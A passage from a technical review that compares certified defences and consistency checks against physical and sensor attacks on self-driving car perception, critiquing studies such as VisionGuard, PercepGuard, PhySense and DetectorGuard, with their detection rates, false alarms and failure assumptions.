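The check by Chen and colleagues scores how well a detector's boxes match the output of a segmentation network, and it needs no earlier frames. They tested all 30 pairings of six detectors and five segmentation networks on 1,000 images from BDD100K. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a lower score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. Every pairing had an AUC above 85%, most were above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

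The best pairs consisted of networks with similar designs. An attack on one network in such a pair usually harms the other too, but Chen and colleagues found that the two then made different mistakes. The networks detected different numbers of nonexistent objects, in different places and with different labels, so few of their detections matched. When the designs differed more, the attack often barely affected the second network, and some of its detections still matched those of the first.

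An adaptive attacker would try to make both networks produce the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues designed such an attack by adding an optimisation term that rewarded similar outputs. The table shows the results for one pair of networks, with accuracy measured as mean average precision (average precision averaged over all classes).

| Attack | Detector accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Consistency score |
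|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding similar outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the score but left it well below the clean average. Even with the strongest reward for similar outputs, the AUC was 0.95. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's design could be improved, so a better attack might lower the AUC.

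These attacks were all digital. For the physical test, the researchers printed an adversarial stop sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found it, and the check logged an alarm.

One sign is too few to estimate a detection rate. The score is also weak against small patches because it covers the whole image. Suppose a street scene contains ten objects and a sticker hides one of them from the detector. The detector finds nine objects, the segmentation network finds ten, and nine match. The matched shares are 1 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.95, higher than the clean average in the table. In a scene with only two objects, hiding one would lower the score to 0.67. A separate score for each part of the image might solve this, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

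### Overlapping cameras

Most of these checks need a list of objects, which an end-to-end driving model may not produce. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector that works directly on the camera images. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views, facing left, ahead and right. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer then relates the three cameras' views to each other, and a second relates the current frame to the previous one. The output is either "benign" or the name of one of three attacks.

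The researchers simulated three attacks in CARLA: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint digital changes that make a detector report ghost objects. They trained AD² on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test example correctly, with no false alarms, and took 0.16 milliseconds per example.

This perfect score covers only the three attacks that AD² was trained on. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that look for unusual images without training on examples of attacks. These could tell blurred images from clean ones but couldn't reliably detect the other two attacks. AD² may therefore depend heavily on its training examples, and the researchers didn't test it on a new type of attack or against an attacker who knew about it.

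Comparing cameras is also better suited to attacks on the sensors than to changes in the scene. A laser shone into one lens doesn't produce the same distortion in the other cameras, whereas two cameras that photograph a stickered stop sign both record the sticker, so their images agree. An earlier check described by Han and colleagues was also aimed at optical attacks on the sensors. It measured the disparity between cameras, meaning the shift in an object's position from one view to the other.

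### Movement and shadows in LiDAR scans

A LiDAR attacker can create a ghost car by firing laser pulses back at the sensor, which records them as reflections from a solid object. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses the fact that a real car rarely appears a few metres ahead without having been visible somewhere else first.

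The 3D-TC2 check gives the previous 20 LiDAR scans to a network called MotionNet, which predicts a map of the current scene viewed from above. Each small cell of the map is labelled "vehicle", "bike", "pedestrian", "other" or "background". Meanwhile, an ordinary LiDAR detector processes the current scan. 3D-TC2 places each of the detector's boxes on the map and finds the most common label among the cells inside it. If the detector reports a car but the most common label is "background", the earlier scans gave no sign of a car there, and 3D-TC2 raises an alarm.

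The researchers added a ghost 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car in each of 362 scans from nuScenes. They assumed the attacker could create up to 200 false points. The table gives the share of ghosts that 3D-TC2 caught among those that fooled the LiDAR detector.

| Ghost object | With PointPillars detector | With SECOND detector |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

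The 95% for cyclists is misleading because, even without an attack, MotionNet labelled only about 1% of the cells in nearby cyclists' boxes "bike". The check would therefore probably raise an alarm for most real cyclists too. MotionNet recognised pedestrians and cyclists much less reliably than cars, and the researchers suggest replacing it with a better way of predicting movement.

Each ghost in this test appeared in a single scan. An attacker who kept a ghost in place for longer would give it a history of detections, but the researchers left this case for future work. They also expect 3D-TC2 to miss an object that the LiDAR detector overlooks from the start, such as a specially shaped obstacle lying in the road, because its absence would be consistent from scan to scan.

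Shadow checks need only one scan. A solid object blocks laser pulses, so the scan contains few or no points behind it. A ghost blocks nothing, so the sensor can still record the road or a wall behind its apparent position. Shadow-Catcher looks for these missing shadows, and CARLO looks for related contradictions in how objects block one another from view. You et al. cite detection rates of 94% for Shadow-Catcher and 94.5% for CARLO. They say 3D-TC2 performs better, but their comparison uses only its result for cars.

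Both shadow checks were designed to detect ghost objects. A 3D-printed obstacle casts a real LiDAR shadow, so its shadow does not indicate an attack. A shadow with no reported object in front of it could in principle reveal a hidden object, but checking for that would be a different test.

### The camera against LiDAR

A camera records colour and texture, while LiDAR records distance and shape, so comparing the two can expose false or missing objects. If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera image shows a person, but the LiDAR scan shows only flat ground. If a patch hides a parked car from the camera's detector, LiDAR pulses still bounce off the car. Some defences build a depth map from camera or LiDAR data and use a neural network to look for such contradictions.

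LiDAR is much less help with a mislabelled sign. It can confirm that a flat object of the right size stands beside the road, but a printed sticker hardly changes the object's shape. Comparing the camera with LiDAR also fails if the shape of a 3D-printed obstacle hides it from both, because their outputs then agree.

### The car's own motion

VisionGuard, the defence that Han and colleagues developed, uses no images or LiDAR scans. It monitors how the self-driving car moves. If a stickered stop sign keeps appearing in the detector's output and disappearing again, the car may brake, release the brakes and then brake again. VisionGuard looks for this kind of irregular motion in four steps:

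1. Estimate the car's current position, heading and speed. GPS and inertial sensors are noisy, so a Kalman filter first predicts the new state from the previous one and the current acceleration, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement. If the predicted speed is 10 metres per second, the measured speed is 10.6 and the filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.25, the corrected speed is 10.15.
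2. Predict the same state from the car's recent motion, using a statistical model called ARIMA. The model adds up recent states and recent prediction errors, each multiplied by a weight learned from normal driving. VisionGuard makes two predictions. The short-term one looks only one step ahead but uses five states spread over the last 25 frames. The long-term one looks five steps ahead and uses the last five frames.
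3. Measure the difference, or residual, between each prediction and the corrected state. If both residuals exceed their thresholds, switch from "normal" to "warning".
4. During the warning, add both residuals to a running total at every step. If the total passes a third threshold before the warning ends, switch to "attack" and slow the car safely to a stop. Otherwise, reset the total to zero and return to "normal".

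The warning state exists because ordinary driving can also be hard to predict. When a car first detects a genuine stop sign and starts braking, both residuals may jump, but they should shrink as the braking becomes steady. Han and colleagues mostly used thresholds of 0.2 for the short-term residual and 0.4 for the long-term one, a warning period of 50 steps, and a limit of 10 on the sum of both residuals over that period. If an attack kept the residuals at 0.3 and 0.5, the total would grow by 0.8 per step and pass the limit at the thirteenth step. If steady braking cut them to 0.05 each, the total would reach about 5 before the warning ended.

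Because VisionGuard doesn't depend on what the attack looks like, the same program can respond to hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks, including those that fool a camera and LiDAR together. It caught all the attacks in its main simulation tests. But it can't identify the object responsible, and it raises an alarm only after the attack has affected the car's driving. Han and colleagues assume that the GPS and inertial sensors are trustworthy and the adversarial object is stationary. They exclude projectors and screens, which an attacker could switch off during a warning and then on again.

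### Fixed points in the scene

A related method uses the camera to check the car's estimate of its own motion. *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang, 2025) tracks fixed points, such as the corners of buildings, from frame to frame. Visual odometry normally uses these points to work out how a camera has moved. This method instead starts from the car's estimated movement and predicts where each point should appear next.

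Suppose a point is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The point appears 1,000 × 2/20, or 100 pixels, to the right of the image's centre. After the car moves forward 1 metre, the point should appear at 1,000 × 2/19, or about 105 pixels. If a false sensor reading makes the car's software estimate a movement of 5 metres, the software predicts 133 pixels, an error of 28 pixels. The method averages such errors over the whole frame to detect false motion readings.

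For attacks on object detection, the method repeats the calculation using only the points inside each bounding box. If those points appear where the method predicted, the object is still there, so the method reports a hiding attack if the object's box has disappeared and a misclassification attack if its label has changed.

In simulation, the method detected 99.5% of attacks in clear conditions, within about 80 milliseconds. It detected none in fog, and it sometimes raised false alarms on motorways because it had fewer stable points to follow. But Xu and colleagues simulated the attacks by rewriting messages inside the car's software, for example by changing a label from "car" to "bird" halfway through a run, rather than by using stickers. They tested real patches only in a small case study with a ground robot, with one patch on an indoor door and another on a stop sign.

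This method needs an earlier correct result for comparison, so it most easily detects an abrupt change halfway through a run. If the detector misses a sign from the moment it comes into view, or misreads it as "Speed Limit 45" throughout, there is no change to detect.

### Can a physical attack work in every frame?

VisionGuard has the same difficulty with steady attacks, because a car that never detects the stop sign drives past it at a constant speed, as the ARIMA model predicts. Han and colleagues therefore argue that no physical attack can keep working as a car approaches, because the distance, angle, light and background all change. They support this with a theorem, a review of published videos and a measurement of how large a stop sign appears in the image.

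According to the theorem, the chance of fooling the detector in every frame shrinks exponentially as the number of frames grows. The proof multiplies the success rates for individual frames, so an attack that works 95% of the time would have a 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%, chance of succeeding in all 70 frames. Multiplying is correct only if the outcomes are independent, but consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light from almost the same place. If the attack always succeeded or failed in all 70 frames together, its chance of complete success would be 95%. If the frames formed seven independent groups of ten, with the same outcome throughout each group, it would be about 70%.

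The bound in the theorem is also much weaker than this multiplication suggests. Its exponent is (2*N*/*d*)(*r* + 1), where *N* is the number of frames, *d* is the image width in pixels, and *r* is a whole number that depends on the success rate and on how small the sign looks when it first comes into view. For 70 frames, an image 416 pixels wide, a sign that is 20 pixels wide at first and a success rate of 95%, the exponent is only about 1.7, so the chance of success in all 70 frames is at most 92%. Han and colleagues call this chance "extremely small", which doesn't follow from their formula.

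Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) are more explicit about independence in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*. Their defence, VisionGuard*, which is a different system despite the similar name, checks each frame separately and takes a majority vote. They prove that the vote can be more accurate than a single check, and list independence between frames as a condition of the proof.

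Their experiments also give some of the best evidence against Han and colleagues' premise. They put stickers on real traffic signs, using Eykholt and colleagues' method, and filmed the signs while approaching from about 15 metres away. The classifier mislabelled the stop sign in 98.4% of frames, the speed limit sign in 99.5% and the yield sign in 77.7%. Even if frames were independent, an attack that succeeds in 99.5% of frames would have a 70% chance of succeeding in 70 frames in a row.

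Kaur and colleagues say they used only a few tens of frames. In a video with 50 usable frames, one correct label would lower the attack's success rate to 98%. An average of 99.5% over videos of that length would mean the classifier was wrong in every frame of most of them. However, the classifier worked on cropped signs, and a detector in a moving car is harder to fool. The wrong label could also have changed from frame to frame, which might still have disturbed the car's motion.

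The review of published videos supports Han and colleagues, who looked for moments when each attack stopped working and concluded that none was consistent over time. In two of Eykholt and colleagues' videos, for example, they found interruptions in the first three or four seconds. One of these attacks had a reported success rate of 100%, but the video shows some failures.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Han and colleagues list no video data for about half of the attacks in the review's table. They also note that in one clip, a hiding attack in a tunnel was not interrupted, and that the camera was shaking badly. Many existing attacks flicker in the videos, but this doesn't establish that a better attack would.

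Han and colleagues drove towards a real stop sign from 50 metres away and recorded its size in 1,470 frames. The sign was small in most of them, but attackers often design their patterns as if all sizes were equally common. Han and colleagues give this as a reason why current attacks fail at a distance. An attacker might build a better attack by using the measured distribution of sizes instead.

VisionGuard also detects an attack only if the failed frames change the car's motion enough to pass all three thresholds. An occasional failed frame is not enough, and a tracker may smooth over a brief change in the detector's output before it affects the brakes. An intermittent attack can still be dangerous. When Sahu and colleagues blurred the camera images only about twice a second, the driving score of one end-to-end model fell from 100 to 36 on their test route.

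Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars and found that a few of the hiding attacks worked every time, which is a more direct reason for doubt. If a car misses the sign throughout its approach, it will not brake for it, so VisionGuard has nothing to detect in the car's motion.

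## When does each kind of defence fail?

A certified defence can fail when an attack exceeds the limits assumed in its proof, or when the proof does not hold for the image. A consistency check can fail when an attack creates no contradiction for it to detect. Knowing how a certified defence works does not help attackers who stay within its limits, but knowing how a consistency check works can help them produce a false report that passes it.

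Other defences without a proof of robustness can also fail when attackers know how they work. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most methods that clean an image before classifying it. In response, they developed the first certified defence against patches.

### Patches beyond the certified limit

A patch can exceed the certified size limit as the car approaches it. In Man and colleagues' road tests, a 40-inch monitor five metres ahead corresponded to a patch of about 20 × 20 pixels in a 416 × 416 image. Width in the image is inversely proportional to distance, so at three metres the same patch would be about 33 pixels wide. DetectorGuard's proof only covers patches up to 32 pixels wide, so the defence may still work at that distance but is not guaranteed to.

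The defender can assume a larger patch from the start, but the masks must then be larger too. If PatchCleanser uses 36 masks on a 224 × 224 image, doubling the assumed patch width from 32 to 64 pixels widens each mask from 64 to 90 pixels, so each mask hides 16% of the image instead of 8%. The classifier must still recognise the sign with any two masks applied, which is why Xiang and colleagues could certify far fewer images against larger patches.

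Most certificates assume a square patch. They also cover a round sticker that fits inside the square, because the attacker may change any of the pixels there, but not a long strip of the same area. Chiang and colleagues found that robustness carried over surprisingly well to other patch shapes, but PatchCleanser certified far fewer images when the threat model allowed any rectangle.

Several stickers, like those that Eykholt and colleagues put on their stop sign, break the assumption of a single patch. Xiang and Mittal limited DetectorGuard to one patch because even that was an unsolved problem for object detectors at the time. Double masking can handle two patches by using two masks in each round, but the classifier must then give the right label under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, the number of combinations rises from 666 for one patch to 82,251 for two. For 32-pixel patches,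 four masks can hide about a third of the image. The defender must also choose the number of patches in advance, since a proof for two doesn't cover three.

### Light and shape

A projector can tint a whole sign, in which case a mask large enough to remove the light also removes the sign. Yu and colleagues note that projected patterns are semi-transparent and overlay an object's surface, whereas a sticker completely covers one part of it.

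Randomised smoothing covers changes to the whole image, but only very faint ones. At night, Man and colleagues' 300-lumen projector could change colour values by up to a tenth of their range from two metres away. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by that much produces a total change with a Euclidean length of about 39. Even if 90% of the noisy copies were labelled "stop", guaranteeing that label against so large a change would require noise with a standard deviation of about 30, which would make any sign unrecognisable.

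Khan and colleagues mention that a laser can saturate a camera's sensor and cause blooming, in which a bright spot spills into neighbouring pixels. An attack that starts within a small region may therefore change pixels that the proof assumes are untouched.

If the attack is a traffic cone with an unusual shape, there is no separate patch to mask, and hiding the altered surface hides the cone from the detector. Certificates for LiDAR instead assume a limit on the number of changed points, but a new shape can change most of the points that the object returns. Under PointCert's voting rule, each moved point can cut the winning label's lead by four votes. A guarantee against 100 moved points would therefore need a lead of more than 400 votes, and so more than 400 groups of points. Each group would then contain few points and be harder to classify. COMMIT covers changes in a vehicle's angle and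 distance, but not in its shape.

### Objects that never had a certificate

An attack can also succeed while staying within the threat model. With DetectorGuard, for example, about 98% of the objects in KITTI had no guarantee against a patch on the object.

Xiang and Mittal argue that this figure is pessimistic, because an object counts as uncertified if the proof fails for even one patch position, while a real attacker may reach only a few. This is reasonable for a patch on a distant wall, but someone who can walk up to a parked car can choose where to put a sticker on it. They also argue that DetectorGuard certifies large objects more often, and that missing a large, nearby object is more dangerous than missing a small, distant one. In VOC, for example, it certified about 60% of dogs against patches close to them.

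Changing DetectorGuard's settings can raise certified recall, but it also causes more false alarms. A lower threshold for marking a cell as part of an object leaves more marks in place under attack, which helps the proof, but it also leaves more stray marks on clean images. Larger windows reduce the stray marks, but a patch then affects more windows.

The car usually can't tell which objects have a certificate, because DetectorGuard's certification procedure needs the object's true bounding box. MRCert avoids this problem, but only for whole-image labels.

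DetectorGuard doesn't cover appearing attacks, but Xiang and Mittal outline an extension that might. An additional classifier would check each reported box and delete any it labelled "background". However, the certified classifiers available to them sometimes misclassified real objects as background, so the extension could delete the box around a real pedestrian.

### False reports that fit the evidence

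Consistency checks have no formal limit for an attack to exceed, and they fail when the false report agrees with the evidence used to check it. Man and colleagues tested this with patches designed to make a detector label a car as a person and to make the car's movement look like a person's to PercepGuard. Among BDD100K tracks in which the attack had changed the car's label, PercepGuard, without speed data, detected 98.7% of attacks with 20 × 20 pixel patches, 90.3% with 40 × 40 and 85.7% with 60 × 60.

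To evade PercepGuard, the attacker has to change a car's label and also make its box tall and narrow. These tasks can conflict, and larger patches provide more pixels for both. Attempting both made the patches less effective at changing the label. With the smallest patches, 73% of cars received the wrong label, compared with 83% when the attacker ignored PercepGuard. With the largest patches, the figures were 88% and 93%, and 12.6% of cars were mislabelled without PercepGuard detecting the attack.

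In another test, the attacker could alter everything except the sky, an area covering more than half of the image. Detection fell to 42.4%. The share of mislabelled cars hardly changed, because pixels away from a car have little effect on its label. However, the attacker could shift the bounding boxes as well as reshape them, so more of the false tracks looked like those of real pedestrians.

Speed data made these attacks much easier to detect. In the CARLA simulator, PercepGuard used the self-driving car's own speed and the other car's relative speed, and detected 99.4% of attacks with 60 × 60 patches and 96.9% of attacks that could alter over half of the image. The earlier figures of 85.7% and 42.4% came from real videos, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that speed data exposes many false tracks.

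On the road, PercepGuard detected every adaptive patch that changed the truck's label, partly because the bounding boxes were unsteady. These trials used only the smallest patch size, which PercepGuard had also handled well on recorded videos. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest size would need a 120-inch outdoor display costing about $40,000. A printed sheet would be much cheaper but couldn't change from frame to frame, and they didn't test whether the patch would need to.

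Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on PhySense:

- The first targeted the texture and behaviour evidence. Of the resulting patterns, 12% got past PhySense at least once.
- Another used the outputs of both the detector and PhySense to guide the design, and 7% of its patterns succeeded at least once.
- The last tried to exploit the way PhySense reuses labels from earlier frames. It never succeeded, because it had to fool PhySense in several earlier frames first.

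Many patterns fooled both systems, but the two wrong labels often didn't match for long, so PhySense still detected the attack. The patterns rarely worked when Yu and colleagues tried them on the road.

These percentages are the share of patterns that succeeded at least once, so they can't be compared directly with PercepGuard's detection rates. They probably also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Most attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Parts of PhySense don't provide gradients, so the researchers had to use a slower search, and they concede that an attacker with enough time and computing power could defeat most of the evidence. Their first attack also didn't target the size evidence, although removing size had reduced PhySense's performance more than removing anything else.

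Some attacks can evade a defence without being designed to. Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with NIC, a check for abnormal activity inside an image classifier. NIC couldn't detect attacks that used ordinary pictures of people, because these produce normal activity in the classifier. PercepGuard usually detected them on the road but missed two at walking speed.

Man and colleagues suggest making the evidence harder to predict, for example by randomly varying the camera's direction or focal length, so that an attacker couldn't calculate in advance which boxes would look right. They didn't test this idea, and PercepGuard would have to learn what normal tracks look like under every camera setting.

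### Small errors with the right label

An attack can be dangerous without changing an object's label or moving its bounding box very far. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues placed ordinary objects near a parked car. The objects made a LiDAR detector misjudge the car's position, typically by no more than a metre, and the detected heading could reverse from one frame to the next. The prediction module then forecast that the parked car would drive into the self-driving car's path.

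The researchers simulated 100 scenes from nuScenes at four speeds each. In more than half of the 400 cases, the self-driving car planned to brake suddenly, accelerate or change lanes. PercepGuard flagged only four of the 400.

PercepGuard wasn't built for this attack, since the label "car" is correct. It is also designed to tolerate small errors in the boxes. When Man and colleagues altered 181 box sequences directly, more than 87% of them needed large changes (an IoU of 0.5 or less with the original boxes) before PercepGuard's output changed. This tolerance helps prevent mislabelling, but it also lets through a one-metre error that matters for planning.

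Lou and colleagues designed a check that looks at heading instead. A car can turn only so far between two frames, and they calculate the limit as

Δ*h* = *v* × Δ*t* × tan(*θ*) / *L*

where *v* is the car's speed, Δ*t* is the time between frames, *θ* is the largest steering angle and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. They set *θ* to 1 radian and *L* to 2.5 metres. At 5 metres per second, with frames 0.1 seconds apart, the limit is about 18 degrees, so a sudden reversal of 180 degrees is impossible. The check flags a scene if the heading changes by more than the limit in at least two frames.

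It flagged 178 of the 400 attacked scenes (44.5%). Replacing the impossible readings with predicted ones reduced the share of false paths that crossed the self-driving car's path from 40% to 25%. The speed in the formula may be a weakness, because a speed calculated from the displaced boxes would also be wrong, and if it were too high, the limit would be too loose.

The attack also worked outside simulation, changing a test car's planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 runs. However, the car travelled at only 5 or 10 kilometres an hour, and the researchers knew the design of its software.

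### Nothing to compare

If a patch hides a pedestrian completely, the detector reports no label, box or track for that pedestrian. Man and colleagues acknowledge that PercepGuard and similar single-sensor checks don't work against such attacks. They suggest using LiDAR to look for objects that the camera has missed, assuming the attacker hasn't compromised both sensors. VisionGuard doesn't need a track of the hidden object, but it works only if the attack is unsteady enough to disturb the car's motion.

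Context checks rely on other objects in the scene. When Man and colleagues tested SCEME on scenes with one to five objects, its performance first fell and then rose as the number increased. PercepGuard's detection rate stayed above 98%, because it uses only the suspect object's own track. More context doesn't guarantee safety, though. Man and colleagues cite a later attack, designed by some of SCEME's creators, that evades context checks.

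SCEME also examines each frame separately. If the detector reports a person in the middle of the road, it may take several frames to tell whether this is someone crossing in front of a stationary car or a mislabelled car moving with the traffic.

A track can be too short or broken to be useful. PercepGuard needs four or five frames to reach its full accuracy, so it offers little help with an object that has just come into view. Yu and colleagues found that when attacks caused the detector to miss an object in some frames, the object seemed to jump forward, so PercepGuard overestimated its speed and classified some cyclists as vehicles. If the attacker's false label was also a vehicle, PercepGuard would find no mismatch.

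PhySense can tolerate a brief interruption because it also uses evidence from earlier frames, but Yu and colleagues describe large, lasting obstructions as an open problem. If a bus blocks the view of a car for several seconds, PhySense can't reliably reconstruct the car's size or movement.

### References that are wrong too

A second source of evidence helps only if it is accurate. Man and colleagues simulated attackers who could falsify both the camera image and PercepGuard's speed data. The tests all used 60 × 60 patches in CARLA.

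| What the attacker controls | Cars mislabelled | Attacks detected | Mislabelled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

Falsifying the self-driving car's own speed does more damage than falsifying the relative speed from LiDAR, which PercepGuard can partly infer from the boxes.

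With all three sensors compromised, PercepGuard did worse than it had on BDD100K with no speed data. Man and colleagues attribute this to larger models being more vulnerable to attack. A simpler explanation is that each extra input the attacker controls provides another way to make the false data look consistent. Man and colleagues consider the combined attack extremely difficult, because the attacker would have to falsify three systems at once and get within a few centimetres of the car to reach the speed sensor.

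Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that combining sensors makes a car secure. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 attack studies they reviewed targeted systems that fuse several sensors, and three of those attacked just one sensor. They also found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack in question.

To illustrate the risk, the researchers added a false pedestrian to a KITTI street scene by inserting an image of a person and a matching cluster of LiDAR points in the same place. The detector identified the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. Its confidence in a real car in the scene was only 0.43, which they attribute to the car's distance. A check that only compared the camera and LiDAR for agreement would have found no contradiction.

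This experiment is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and colleagues call the detector a PointPillars fusion model, but elsewhere in the paper they describe PointPillars as an algorithm that processes LiDAR points. If the model ignored the camera image, the false points alone produced the pedestrian. A run with only one sensor falsified would have settled the question, but they report none. The attack was also entirely digital, so it left out practical obstacles such as the filters in car cameras that block most infrared light and the difficulty of placing false LiDAR points precisely.

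The other study tested whether an uncorrupted sensor can make up for a corrupted one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied eight distortions to camera images and three to radar data from nuScenes. They tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth.

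The radar did little to compensate for a bad image. The two detection models lost 14% and 20% of their average precision with the weakest vertical blur, and both lost about 25% with the strongest. Depth estimates were affected more. The researchers highlight a 251% increase in error under the weakest blur, but that was the worst-affected model, and another model's error roughly doubled.

Corrupting the radar had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced the detection models' average precision by only about 3%. Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain that these models usually find objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match. This makes the models robust to false radar data, but it also limits how much radar can correct the camera. If a patch hides a car from the camera, the model may discard the radar points that could have revealed it.

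A consistency check would therefore need to compare the sensors' data before the model merges it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues recommend checks between sensors but didn't test one. Their attacks blurred or distorted whole images and had no specific target, so the results don't show how fusion would handle a sticker.

### Which failures are silent

A failure is silent if the car receives no warning that its perception may be wrong. Silent failures are the most dangerous kind because nothing prompts the car to slow down or use another source of information. The table lists the main assumptions behind each kind of defence and what happens when those assumptions don't hold.

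| Defence | Assumption | What breaks it | Is the failure silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | The patch is within the size limit | A display that looks larger as the car approaches | Often; an alarm may still sound, but nothing guarantees it |
| Certified | There are no more patches than the proof allows | Several stickers on one sign | Often, for the same reason |
| Certified | Most of the image is unchanged | Light projected over the whole sign | Often |
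| Certified | The object is recognisable without the altered area | A cone whose whole shape is the attack | Often |
| Certified | The proof holds for this image | A small object, or a patch on the object itself | Usually; MRCert can show that a frame has no certificate |
| Consistency check | The false report contradicts the evidence | A patch that changes both the label and the box | Yes |
| Consistency check | Dangerous errors are large | A parked car that appears to move by a metre | Yes, unless another check covers heading or position |
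| Consistency check | The detector reports the object | A patch that hides a pedestrian | Yes, if the check relies on the object's track |
| Consistency check | There is enough evidence to compare | A short track, an empty road or a blocked view | Not necessarily; the system can record that it couldn't run the check |
| Consistency check | The reference is accurate | A false speed reading, or matching false camera and LiDAR data | Yes, if the false readings agree |

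## Which detects more attacks, and at what cost in false alarms and delay?

Few researchers have tested certified defences and consistency checks against the same attacks. Han and colleagues did so with a simulated stop sign, comparing DetectorGuard, PercepGuard and their own VisionGuard against two attacks. SLAP, which was designed for a projector, hides the sign from the detector. ShapeShifter puts a pattern on the sign, in this test to make the detector read it as "speed limit 50".

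| Defence | SLAP: detected | SLAP: delay | ShapeShifter: detected | ShapeShifter: delay | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 71.1% | 7.22 s | 0% | – | 117.2 ms |
| PercepGuard | 0% | – | 100% | 6.73 s | 32 ms |
| VisionGuard | 100% | 6.54 s | 100% | 5.03 s | 3.1 ms |

VisionGuard has or ties for the best figure in every column. But the test is stronger evidence of which attacks each defence covers than of which defence is better.

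### What the detection rates measure

Both zeros were predictable, because the test used one hiding attack and one misclassification attack, and each defence could not detect one of them. PercepGuard compares an object's label with its track, and a hidden sign has neither. DetectorGuard checks for objects without a box and ignores labels, so it raises no alarm when a stop sign is labelled "speed limit 50".

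DetectorGuard's 71.1% is also uncertified because, as Han and colleagues explain, the SLAP pattern isn't confined to a small patch, so it falls outside DetectorGuard's threat model. The figure measures how often the alarm sounded, without a guarantee that it would. A test with one known pattern also can't show the value of a proof that covers every pattern within its limit.

The researchers recorded 45 runs, covering five conditions, three starting speeds, and various sign angles and maps. Since 71.1% is 32 out of 45, there were probably 45 runs for each attack. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for DetectorGuard would be about 57% to 82%, and the lower limit for a perfect score would be about 92%. The gap between DetectorGuard and VisionGuard on SLAP is therefore too large to be chance. But the runs were variations on a few scenes with the same two attacks, so we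 can infer little from the intervals about other attacks.

PercepGuard's perfect score on ShapeShifter is harder to explain, because stop signs and speed limit signs leave similar tracks and Man and colleagues never trained PercepGuard to tell them apart. Han and colleagues say they fine-tuned the object detector on German traffic signs, but they don't say how they adapted PercepGuard.

PercepGuard's network may have had no "speed limit 50" class. Its output could then never match the false label, so it would catch every attack but also raise a false alarm at every genuine 50 sign. Alternatively, the network may have learned where the stop sign stood in the simulated scenes, or reacted to bounding boxes that the attack made unstable. A drive past genuine speed limit signs would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

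### One alarm in a hundred frames

Each run lasted 10 seconds at 10 frames a second. For DetectorGuard and PercepGuard, Han and colleagues counted a run as detected if the defence raised an alarm in any frame. This rule makes both detections and false alarms more likely. If a defence wrongly flags 1% of clean frames and the frames are independent, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of raising at least one false alarm in a 100-frame run.

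DetectorGuard's false positive rate on KITTI street scenes was 1.7% per image. At that rate, it would raise an alarm in 82% of clean 100-frame runs if the frames were independent, which is more often than it detected SLAP. Consecutive frames are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. It would be 16% if each run behaved like ten independent groups of identical frames. Han and colleagues don't report how often DetectorGuard or PercepGuard raised an alarm in clean runs, so some of the two defences' detections may have been false alarms that happened to occur during an attack.

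Other researchers combine frames more strictly. When Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two single-frame checks, they scored each track by the share of frames flagged or by the longest run of flagged frames, and the share worked better. Kaur and colleagues use a majority vote.

Requiring more flagged frames before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose a check flags 30% of attacked frames and 1% of clean ones, with each frame independent of the others. Over 10 frames, raising an alarm on any flagged frame would catch 97% of attacks and give a false alarm in 9.6% of clean sequences. Requiring at least three flagged frames would cut false alarms to about 0.01% but reduce detection to 62%. A detection rate should therefore be reported with the false positive rate measured under the same rule.

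Repeating the three-way test with new attacks would be hard. Han and colleagues published their code and saved sensor data, but LGSVL's developers have stopped maintaining the simulator, so other researchers can't use it to insert new adversarial signs.

### How defences perform in other teams' tests

Yu and colleagues ran PercepGuard's published code on the attacks they used to test PhySense. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of them, close to the rates its creators reported. But its false positive rate was 23.3%, compared with 5% in the original tests on real videos. PhySense's rate was about 5% or less.

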